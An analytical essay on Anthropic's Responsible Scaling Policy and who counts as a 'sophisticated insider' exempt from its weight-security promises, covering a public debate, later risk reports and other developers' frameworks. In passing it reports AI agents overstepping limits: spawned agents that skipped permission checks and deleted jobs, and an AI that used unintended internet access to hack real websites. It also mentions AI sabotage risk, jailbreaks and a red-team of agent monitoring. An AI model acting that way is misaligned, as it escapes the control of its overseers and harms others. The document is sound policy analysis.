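The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to mitigating most insider risk, with an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version changed this in a footnote that divides insiders into basic and sophisticated. Sophisticated insiders have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access to them. The name is misleading because it describes a person's access and not their skill, so an ordinary research engineer could qualify.

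Anthropic expected a weapons disaster to come from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. They would more probably do this through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. For a model that could automate research, Anthropic saw the danger as the AI itself sabotaging work inside the company, which would not require theft. It added that too few employees were capable of stealing a model to affect the risk much.

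Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision". Critics were less sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees had this access. One also pointed out that criminals typically hack an insider and use that person's account, so a company that does not defend against its insiders may also be poorly defended against criminals.

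This is a good objection, but Anthropic had partly addressed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a form of two-party approval in which an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore less likely to be enough to get access to the weights.

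None of the reasons for the May change mentions partner firms.

### Habryka's argument

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka starts from the list of attackers in Anthropic's security commitments. The list includes corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host Anthropic's models.

Claude was available in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, and on the day he published, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host it too. He inferred that copies of the weights sat in a large number of these companies' ordinary data centres. This is almost certainly true, at least for the regions that run the model themselves, because a machine cannot run a model without its weights.

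An espionage team normally acts on a senior executive's orders. Habryka believed that a team with such backing could extract the weights from the hardware, though this was disputed. If he was right, Anthropic was not highly protected against espionage teams at three of the world's largest companies, and so was probably violating its own policy.

Habryka anticipated two defenses from Anthropic. The first was that partner executives counted as insiders, whom the May change had excluded. He replied that everyone he had talked to took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and that it would be a big stretch to include the staff of every company with access to the machines.

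The other exemption that might have covered partner companies was for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Habryka argued that a company stealing from its own data centre would not need a zero-day attack. He also thought that a list that included Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations.

This part of his case is weaker than he suggests. Anthropic defined the group by what its members can do, whatever method they use in a particular theft. Google has a well-known team that finds zero-day flaws, and few private organisations have more resources than these three companies. Anthropic made the exception for groups whose ability to do harm its model would not meaningfully increase, and that reason fits these companies too. Google, for example, makes Gemini and would gain little such ability from Claude. But neither of the Anthropic employees who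 replied relied on this exception, so there is no sign that the company meant it to cover its hosts.

Habryka added in a postscript that the Microsoft deal probably made things much worse. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Google's or Amazon's, so attackers might succeed even without an executive's help. He said he was not confident of this and offered little evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

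He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He suggested that developers might race less if competitors could steal the results, and that a worried government could examine a stolen model, though he called this a terrible substitute for proper audits. He wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. His reading of the text is more credible because he was not using it to demand stronger security.

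### What Clinton and Karnofsky replied

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied very briefly that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

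Clinton's two answers mean different things but are consistent, because Anthropic can apply the same standard in every data centre while exempting some people from it in all of them. A reader who saw only the first answer might think that Anthropic claimed to be safe from a vice-president at Amazon, but Clinton did not say so publicly.

Anthropic's documents support his first answer. The policy required the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the ASL-3 criteria. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic also said that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, code review by more than one person, access approval and protections against insider threats. But the partner operates these controls, and its executives may be able to grant exceptions to them.

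Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario. When Habryka repeated that partners' staff were not insiders, Karnofsky looked up the term and linked to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which he thought was closer to his own reading.

CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. This supports Karnofsky's view that an insider need not be on the victim's payroll.

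The definition is less helpful for a cloud executive because it depends on whose resources the person can use. A manager at Amazon has authorised access to Amazon's buildings and servers, and is therefore an insider at Amazon. The manager is also an insider at Anthropic only if Anthropic has given them access to something, most obviously the weights on Amazon's machines. Karnofsky could say that Anthropic entrusted the weights to Amazon and so to the people who run it, while Habryka could say that Anthropic did so on the understanding that nobody at Amazon would look at the weights.

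Another participant in the discussion searched RAND's 2024 report, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance. The report gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies that there are other kinds, but almost everywhere else it mentions only employees. Its usage therefore does not settle the question.

Karnofsky also defended the wider category on its merits, arguing that people with authorised access are hard to stop for much the same reasons whoever employs them, and that a company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. The second argument is stronger for Anthropic's staff than for a host's, because Anthropic chooses and vets its own engineers, while Amazon chooses its vice-presidents and Anthropic may never learn their names.

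His strongest argument was that the main worry at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that it was enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers. A theft by a cloud company would not add much to that danger, although it might with more capable models.

This argument is persuasive about a company that wants a competitor's model for its own research, because a company like Amazon does not want to arm terrorists. It is less persuasive about an executive who steals for money. Operation Zero, which bought Peter Williams's code, passed some of the stolen tools to other unauthorised users. A model sold the same way could reach the people that the ASL-3 standard is meant to stop.

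### Authorised access or any access

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider would include 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he had asked had expected it to include 50 to 100.

Karnofsky replied that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition. He did not think thousands of people at partner firms had authorised access to the weights.

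Habryka argued that authorisation did not matter, because a thief is willing to act without permission. The relevant group is therefore everyone who can get at the machines. The footnote refers to "systems that process model weights", and data-centre executives at the three companies have access to those systems. He thought the executives could more or less walk up to the machines, and could probably log in to accounts on them.

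Karnofsky then conceded that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote used different words.

Karnofsky's concession weakens his original reply by shrinking the exempt group. If only people with authorised access to the weights are exempt, a vice-president without that authorisation counts as an ordinary attacker, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky accepted this. He said he considered partners' staff in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this was not his call and he did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls.

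Habryka and Karnofsky ended up agreeing about what Anthropic had promised regarding most of a host's staff, but disagreeing about whether it had delivered. Neither was very confident, but Habryka thought that many senior people at the hosts could probably take the weights, while Karnofsky guessed that someone who could log in to the machines but wasn't authorised to see the weights would find it quite difficult to take them.

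Habryka and Karnofsky still did not agree about who at the hosts was authorised. Habryka was surprised that anyone there was. He wondered whether the group included chief executives such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella, which would exempt the people with the strongest motive for theft. Karnofsky said that several of Habryka's inferences seemed wrong, but he did not say who was authorised.

The table shows what each reading implies.

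| Who is a sophisticated insider | Habryka's estimate of the number | What Anthropic's promise covers at a host |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access | 50 to 100 | Everyone, including all executives |
| Also partners' staff with authorised access to the weights | Hundreds at the partners, or perhaps only tens | Everyone except the authorised few |
| Also partners' staff with any access to the machines | 2,000 to 3,000 | Hardly anyone in a position to steal the weights |

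Habryka's numbers are an outsider's guesses, and he lowered his middle estimate from hundreds to possibly tens because he did not know whom Anthropic counted. Karnofsky said only that more people count as insiders at Anthropic than at its partners. If he is right, and Habryka is right that 50 to 100 people at Anthropic qualify, then fewer than 100 people at partners do. Neither Anthropic nor its hosts appear to have published a count.

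The size of the group matters because even very honest people become a risk in large numbers. Suppose that each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. With *N* such people, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − 0.9999^*N*.

The estimated chance of a theft is about 1% for 100 people, 5% for 500 and 26% for 3,000. The last figure is too high, since many people who can reach a machine could not get the weights out of it and would never consider trying. But Anthropic justified the May change partly by saying that few employees could steal a model. That reason is sound for 100 people but weak for 3,000, so it counts against the widest reading.

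### What the text settles

The 2025 policy's security standard covered corporate espionage teams, with no exception for companies that host the models. It applied to models in partners' data centres as well as on Anthropic's own systems. The footnote defined a sophisticated insider by access to systems, whatever its drafters intended.

The meaning of "insider" is less clear, because Anthropic did not define the word in its glossary. Several passages support Habryka's position. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". Anthropic justified the change by referring to the number of "employees" who could steal a model. The section on the lower ASL-2 standard covers suppliers under one heading and the insider risk programme under another, "Workforce".

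The phrase about people who "can request time-limited access" also resembles Anthropic's system for approving its own employees' requests. This resemblance supports Habryka's view of who counts as an insider but Karnofsky's view of access, because the people who can make such a request are presumably those the system might authorise. The drafters were probably thinking of Anthropic's own engineers and not of cloud executives.

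The best textual argument for the wider reading comes from the rule about partners' environments. If the standard applies in Amazon's data centre as it does at Anthropic, then exempting Amazon's most trusted staff would be the natural equivalent of exempting Anthropic's. Anthropic also asked partners for their own "insider threat protections", so it evidently regarded their staff as insiders in some sense. But this argument applies only to an executive who betrays Amazon, because one who steals on Amazon's behalf is not abusing Amazon's trust.

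Habryka also put the question to between five and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and to two chatbots, Claude and Gemini, and reported that they agreed with him. This is weak evidence, since he chose the people and chatbots are easily influenced by how a user frames a question. He estimated about a 75% chance that a neutral third party would side with him, which seems fair given the text.

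The policy does not specify how to treat an attacker that belongs to two categories, such as a corporate espionage team that works through a sophisticated insider. Anthropic did address this for governments, placing state programmes that target it through "insider compromise" out of scope. It wrote nothing similar about companies, which suggests that a corporate team using an insider stays in scope. But the exemption for sophisticated insiders does not depend on whom they work for.

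If the exemption takes priority, the promise about corporate espionage loses most of its value. Habryka asked what a company like Toyota would do with Claude's weights. The most likely corporate thief is another AI developer or a large technology company, and three such companies were hosting Claude.

Two of Habryka's other examples go too far. He said that on Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing companies, with a request not to use them, and still comply. That would violate the standard, which also called for strong access controls. Anthropic expected these to include encryption and minimal access to the weights. Habryka also inferred that Anthropic would not regard it as a security incident if such an executive copied Claude to a personal computer. Karnofsky answered that leaving an attacker out of scope does not mean that Anthropic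 would ignore a theft. Habryka then accepted that permission to access the weights is different from permission to move them to a new machine.

Anthropic could also argue that the phrase "most attackers" in its promise allows for a few strong exceptions. That defence would make the list of attackers almost meaningless, because the company could use it to excuse a failure against any group on the list.

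The promise probably covered a host's executives, except perhaps a few with authorised access to the weights. Habryka has not shown that Anthropic broke it, because whether it did depends on security arrangements that neither Anthropic nor its hosts have published in full.

When the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's rule was to follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and to aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Clinton and Karnofsky held neither position, and nobody who did seems to have given a public ruling. The rule also makes a promise of this kind hard to break, because Anthropic decides what its own unclear wording means.

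### What happened to the wording

Karnofsky said he would advocate for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point. Habryka most wanted an explicit exception for major computing providers. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic use a different word from "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the term.

Anthropic did none of these. The disputed footnote stayed in force for three more months, until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole document. The new version drops the list of attackers and the two kinds of insider. Anthropic explained that specific lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future models, and that it now preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about risk. Karnofsky made a similar point in the same discussion, saying that so much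 detail in the policy was unlikely to be a good idea.

Anthropic does not say in the new text whether a partner's staff are insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry mention malicious employees "and other insiders", and call for controls on employees and contractors up to the developer's chief executive, but do not mention the host's chief executive. The recommendation closest to Habryka's preferred exception is that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. That would exempt Google or Microsoft only if such a regime existed.

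In April 2026, Anthropic reworded two other passages that readers had found unclear, one about the pace of AI research and one about its freedom to pause development. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers changes through July, records no clarification of who counts as an insider.

The old wording still matters a little, because Anthropic promised in the new policy to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anyone checking whether it has kept that promise needs to know whom those protections originally covered.

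## What AI developers' security plans cover

Anthropic removed the list of attackers from its policy in February 2026 but still publishes one in the risk reports that accompany the policy. Readers therefore have to consult several documents together to judge whether a developer's plan would stop a senior person at a partner firm. It helps to ask whether the plan names insiders, partners' staff and executives, which of its controls would still work against someone who can give orders, and whether there are any outside checks.

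Anthropic's documents are detailed enough to answer most of these, though some of the answers conflict.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standards on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to build better protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

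For some models, Anthropic recommends much stronger security to developers than its own plan requires. One example is a model that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such a model at roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, which should stop the routine operations of leading state hackers. Its own plan calls for protection at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, which it designed to stop most non-state attackers.

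Executives appear only in the recommendations, which would limit what a developer's own staff, including its chief executive, can do with models that automate the work of top research teams. The aim is to stop insiders from using or modifying the company's models to cause a catastrophe. The recommendations are not aimed at an executive who copies the weights to sell them, although the same restrictions and monitoring would presumably make that harder.

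Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts with partner firms, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. This review would be a good time to require a second approver who works for Anthropic, but version 3.4 of the policy sets no terms for these contracts. The policy also omits the 2025 rule that Anthropic document how a partner's environment meets its security standard.

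Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The policy describes this channel as one for Anthropic's staff, so an engineer at a hosting firm who received a strange order about Claude would have to find another way to report the order.

### The attackers it leaves out

The weight-security sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) list almost the same attackers as the 2025 policy and again leave out sophisticated insiders. The term that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over therefore remained in use after the policy that contained it was no longer in effect.

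Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" differently in two places. One passage excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process weights, as if these were two groups. A footnote elsewhere treats them as one group and adds people who can request temporary access. The difference matters for a vice-president at a partner that hosts the models, who probably has no standing login but might get one by asking. The footnote would put that person out of scope if partners' staff count as insiders. Under the first passage, the answer depends on what "sophisticated" means. Neither passage mentions partners' staff.

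Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has also changed. In May 2025 it argued that its models did not warrant protection against these people. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. A more capable model could invalidate the first reason, but the second is an admission about the company's defences and applies however dangerous the model is.

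According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the next report, the scope stayed the same in August. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. This is probably true, and it is more useful to customers than an ambitious promise because they can plan around it.

Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, for reasons that the blogger finds plausible:

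- New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is uneven.
- Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers gain skill more quickly than developers can respond.
- Stricter checks on customers, and defences against imitating a model from its answers, make it harder to get at a model's abilities by other means. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

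Hosting providers differ widely in security, which is a reason to look at each one separately rather than rely on a single promise about "partners."

### Ten controls against someone with authority

In February, Anthropic described ten notable controls, and the August report lists the same ten. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would work against a senior person at Anthropic and against one at a host.

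| Control | Against an executive at Anthropic | Against an executive at a host |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | Good, if the executive cannot raise the limit | Good only where the host cannot raise it either |
| A second employee approves access to weights | Depends on who chooses the second person | Covers only people who ask Anthropic for access |
| Weights cannot go to storage outside the secure area | Good, if the executive cannot change the rule | Weaker, because the host runs the storage |
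| Separate network zones | Some help | Weaker, because the host runs much of the network |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Good, if somebody else receives the alarms | Limited to what reaches Anthropic's logs |
| Approved software only, hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly logins, approved network locations | Little help | Little help |

Five of the ten controls are in the last row. They are sensible measures against criminals who infect a laptop or steal an employee's password, which is how many thefts begin, but an executive with a genuine account and device passes all of them.

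Two-party approval is the most interesting case, since it can be strong or nearly useless depending on a detail that Anthropic does not publish. Suppose that one employee in ten would approve an odd request from the boss. If the system picks the approver at random, the executive has a 10% chance of success. If the executive can go from one subordinate to the next, the chance that at least one of ten people agrees is

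1 − 0.9^10,

or about 65%. With twenty subordinates it is 88%.

On average, nine people would refuse the executive before one agreed, and each of the nine would be a witness. A refused request is a valuable warning if the system records it and sends it to somebody outside the executive's chain of command, but most companies would probably treat it as an ordinary rejected form.

Anthropic also lists physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the six kinds of attack it prepares for. None of its ten published controls is physical, and most of them protect Anthropic's own staff accounts and laptops. Anthropic presumably has other controls, since it calls these ten "notable" and does not claim the list is complete.

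The public version of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* omits the company's caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify the six. This is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief. But the affected controls could be anywhere from nearly perfect to easily waived, and readers cannot tell whether any of the caveats concerns senior staff.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of the security it intended to build for ASL-3, which included some measures suited to the threat from senior insiders. These were an insider threat programme that encourages staff to report risks, exercises that simulate an attack by an insider, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and decoys such as fake model weights. Decoys work against insiders of any rank, except those who know which weights are fake.

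### The roadmap to 2027

Anthropic publishes its security goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October 2026. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

This is probably the most useful goal on the list for catching someone senior. Software that reads the records, unlike an employee, does not rely on a vice-president for promotion. It could also connect small requests made to different subordinates who each saw nothing odd. But someone still has to receive the findings, and at Trenchant that would have been Peter Williams. The goal also concerns Anthropic's own development work, so a host's entry records and administrators' logs would help only if the host shared them.

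*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose use of AI went unlogged and who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic's automated monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters. Nobody accuses the employee of wrongdoing, but a thief in the same position would have had no reason to delete jobs and draw attention.

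The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raised a similar doubt about records that nobody reads. In one evaluation, an AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review of old records prompted by events at OpenAI.

Another goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its models run on. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centres and makes more "bare-metal" deployments, in which its software runs on a machine without a cloud provider's software underneath.

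If Anthropic owned its data centres, a host company's executives would no longer be a route to its weights. Anthropic would keep the entry records and choose the technicians. But it would have to guard against its own managers, construction firms and maintenance contractors, and it has less experience of running data centres than Amazon or Google. The move will take years, and until it is complete Anthropic's weights will be held both in its own buildings and in those of other companies.

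Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the main security goal is mid-2027, after such systems could arrive.

The roadmap also includes "moonshots", more speculative research projects on security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the candidates from February. Three of them bear directly on insiders:

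- a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles
- a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development
- a trial in which staff, including researchers, work with models only through an interface and never handle the raw weights

In April Anthropic chose two other projects. It may be pursuing some of the rejected ones elsewhere, but it has no public deadline for them.

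One of the chosen projects was a small prototype of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had prioritised other work over the matching physical security.

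The other project, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would expose someone who secretly altered or replaced the model, but it would not prevent or detect the theft of a copy.

### Who checks from outside

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Otherwise, a review takes place if Anthropic wants one or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, asks for one. According to thezvi, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report. He thought it should at least ask for one next time.

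The rules for these reviews are fairly strict. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the document, have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic looks for expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, which is of little use for judging whether a data-centre manager could get round an access control. Reviewers assess the reasoning in a document, and the policy doesn't require them to inspect a host's building or question its staff.

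About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review excludes results, so the reviewer could confirm that the risk report came out on time without forming a view on whether the weights were safe. In February Anthropic wrote that it had tried to align its security programme broadly with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Companies normally use outside audits to show that they meet these standards. The standards cover ordinary business security, and Anthropic says it had to go beyond them to protect weights.

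In a more demanding test in February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the test found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test for senior insiders would give a tester the authority of a vice-president, at Anthropic or at a host, to see who objected. Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, which might make such a test easier to arrange within the company.

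Staff can partly substitute for outsiders. Anthropic used to require that all employees with ordinary clearance see the complete risk reports. Since July it has required only that at least 200 see them, because some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely. The change reduces the number of people who could steal the details, but also the number who could notice that the public version leaves out something important.

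### The other developers

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that in every policy it examined, developers committed to protecting model weights against more sophisticated thieves as the models become more dangerous, though the wording of these commitments varied widely.

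Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties its security to RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help with certain weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's scale includes insiders starting at SL3, so SL2 does not require protection against them. The scale does not distinguish insiders by rank, so neither it nor the framework addresses executives specifically.

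Microsoft promised in its February 2025 framework to protect models that pose a high risk against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. xAI aimed in its August 2025 framework to stop a motivated thief without state backing. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. That promise is hard to break because Meta judges what is practicable. OpenAI's April 2025 revision required strong security for models with "high" capability. For the "critical" level above it, the company said it would halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

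Microsoft and Amazon also host other developers' models, but their safety frameworks cover only their own. The frameworks are meant to protect society from the models each company develops, so they don't address the risk that a host's executives could steal a competitor's model. Amazon's February 2025 framework pointed to the Nitro System, whose restrictions on staff also protect customers such as Anthropic in practice. For assurance of that protection, however, customers have to rely on their contracts and on AWS's public claims about Nitro.

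### What outside rules ask for

RAND's 2024 study recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, set up insider threat programmes and adopt confidential computing. Each measure would help prevent theft by an executive at a company hosting the weights if the developer applied it to the host's systems. But keeping the weights on a few systems is difficult for a developer that serves customers from three clouds, because every additional region needs its own copy.

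California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. This wording covers a vice-president at a company that hosts the model, whether or not that person counts as an insider. However, the law sets no particular level of protection, so a developer could presumably comply by admitting that it cannot stop such people.

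SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but it counts a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A secret sale to a foreign government might never qualify. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June 2026 policy proposal, uses the law's definition of catastrophic risk but treats any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This rule suits insider theft better because the harm may come long after the weights are copied. It still depends on the developer discovering the theft, so a reporting duty would work better if it also applied to hosts.

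The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on insiders. Companies that sign it must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They should also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. The phrase "might reasonably obtain" comes close to Habryka's view that what matters is who can get at the machines. A developer could still argue that a cloud provider's executives are not its contractors, or that it has met the requirement by guarding against unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules, and Meta declined to sign.

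Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh among their priorities. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Audits are still an obvious way to address the lack of outside checks, but an audit of a developer would cover a partner's executives only if the auditors could also enter the partner's premises.

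### Why developers leave senior insiders out, and what critics answer

Anthropic first justified the exclusion by arguing that people were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak than through theft. It now expects theft to become more attractive as it closes easier routes to misuse, which weakens that argument.

A stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the product customers see. In August 2026, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, was available only by invitation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Fable 5, the generally available version, has identical weights. The main difference is that Fable 5 has a broader set of classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who takes the weights does not get these filters. Any partner that hosts Fable 5 therefore holds the weights of the model that Anthropic considered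 too risky to offer to everyone.

attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, argues that theft of models at this level could accelerate cyberattacks or help somebody start a pandemic. As evidence, the post cites a fall in the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working exploit, from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. This is only indirect evidence about theft, because attackers could have achieved much of that speed with models they had paid for. The security blogger thinks that some freely available models, such as GLM 5.3, are as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing it would add little to what anyone can download. But that argument protects only models that open ones have already matched, and a thief would prefer the others.

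The stronger reason is that defending against the best attackers takes engineers away from other safety work and slows down everyone who works under the restrictions. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's priorities. He also said he understood better than before how hard it was to protect weights against the strongest attackers. Gekker and colleagues similarly argue that leading developers face state threats that no company can handle alone, and recommend public funding for security that a company could not justify commercially.

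Habryka largely agreed about the difficulty. He had told Anthropic's staff for years that they could not keep out state hackers, and he was annoyed that they had dismissed him. He complained that the old promise had misled people. Some people he talked to wanted the United States to beat China to advanced AI and had assumed that Anthropic could keep China from stealing it.

Anthropic puts both states and all insiders with access in the category it cannot defend against, and so excuses itself from some fairly cheap measures. States are hard to stop, but that does not justify leaving out every insider. Requiring someone at Anthropic to give approval before a host can release a decryption key would cost far less than moving research onto isolated networks. It might well stop a vice-president who wanted money, though not an intelligence service with an agent in each company.

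The third reason is competition, since a careful developer that stopped would lose its influence to careless ones. This is a reasonable argument against pausing development for years, but a much weaker one against contract terms, since a rule about who approves an exception at a data centre does not delay a model. Negotiating such a rule might require concessions, especially to Amazon and Google, which own part of Anthropic and supply the machines it needs.

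thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected more generally that under the new policy, developers promise to make a good case for safety but "They decide what is a good argument." The roadmap's goals, he added, are not commitments either. This is fair, and it applies to the 2025 policy too, because Anthropic could change that whenever it liked and did. Specific wording at least gave outsiders something to check. Habryka could hold Anthropic to the phrase "corporate espionage teams" in 2025, and there is no equally definite phrase in version 3.4.

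Anthropic's answers to the five questions differ between the protections it reports and the standards it recommends to everyone.

| Question | Weight-security sections, February 2026 | Industry recommendations, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name insiders? | Yes, but it excludes those with access to systems that process weights | Yes, including those with the most access |
| Does it name partners' staff? | No | Contractors, with no mention of hosts |
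| Does it name executives? | No | The developer's own, up to the chief executive |
| What would work against someone who gives orders? | Limits on outgoing data, storage rules and monitoring, if the executive cannot change them | Internal compartments, controls and monitoring |
| Does anyone outside check? | Only in certain cases, or if the trust asks | Ideally a third party that judges every developer's case for safety |
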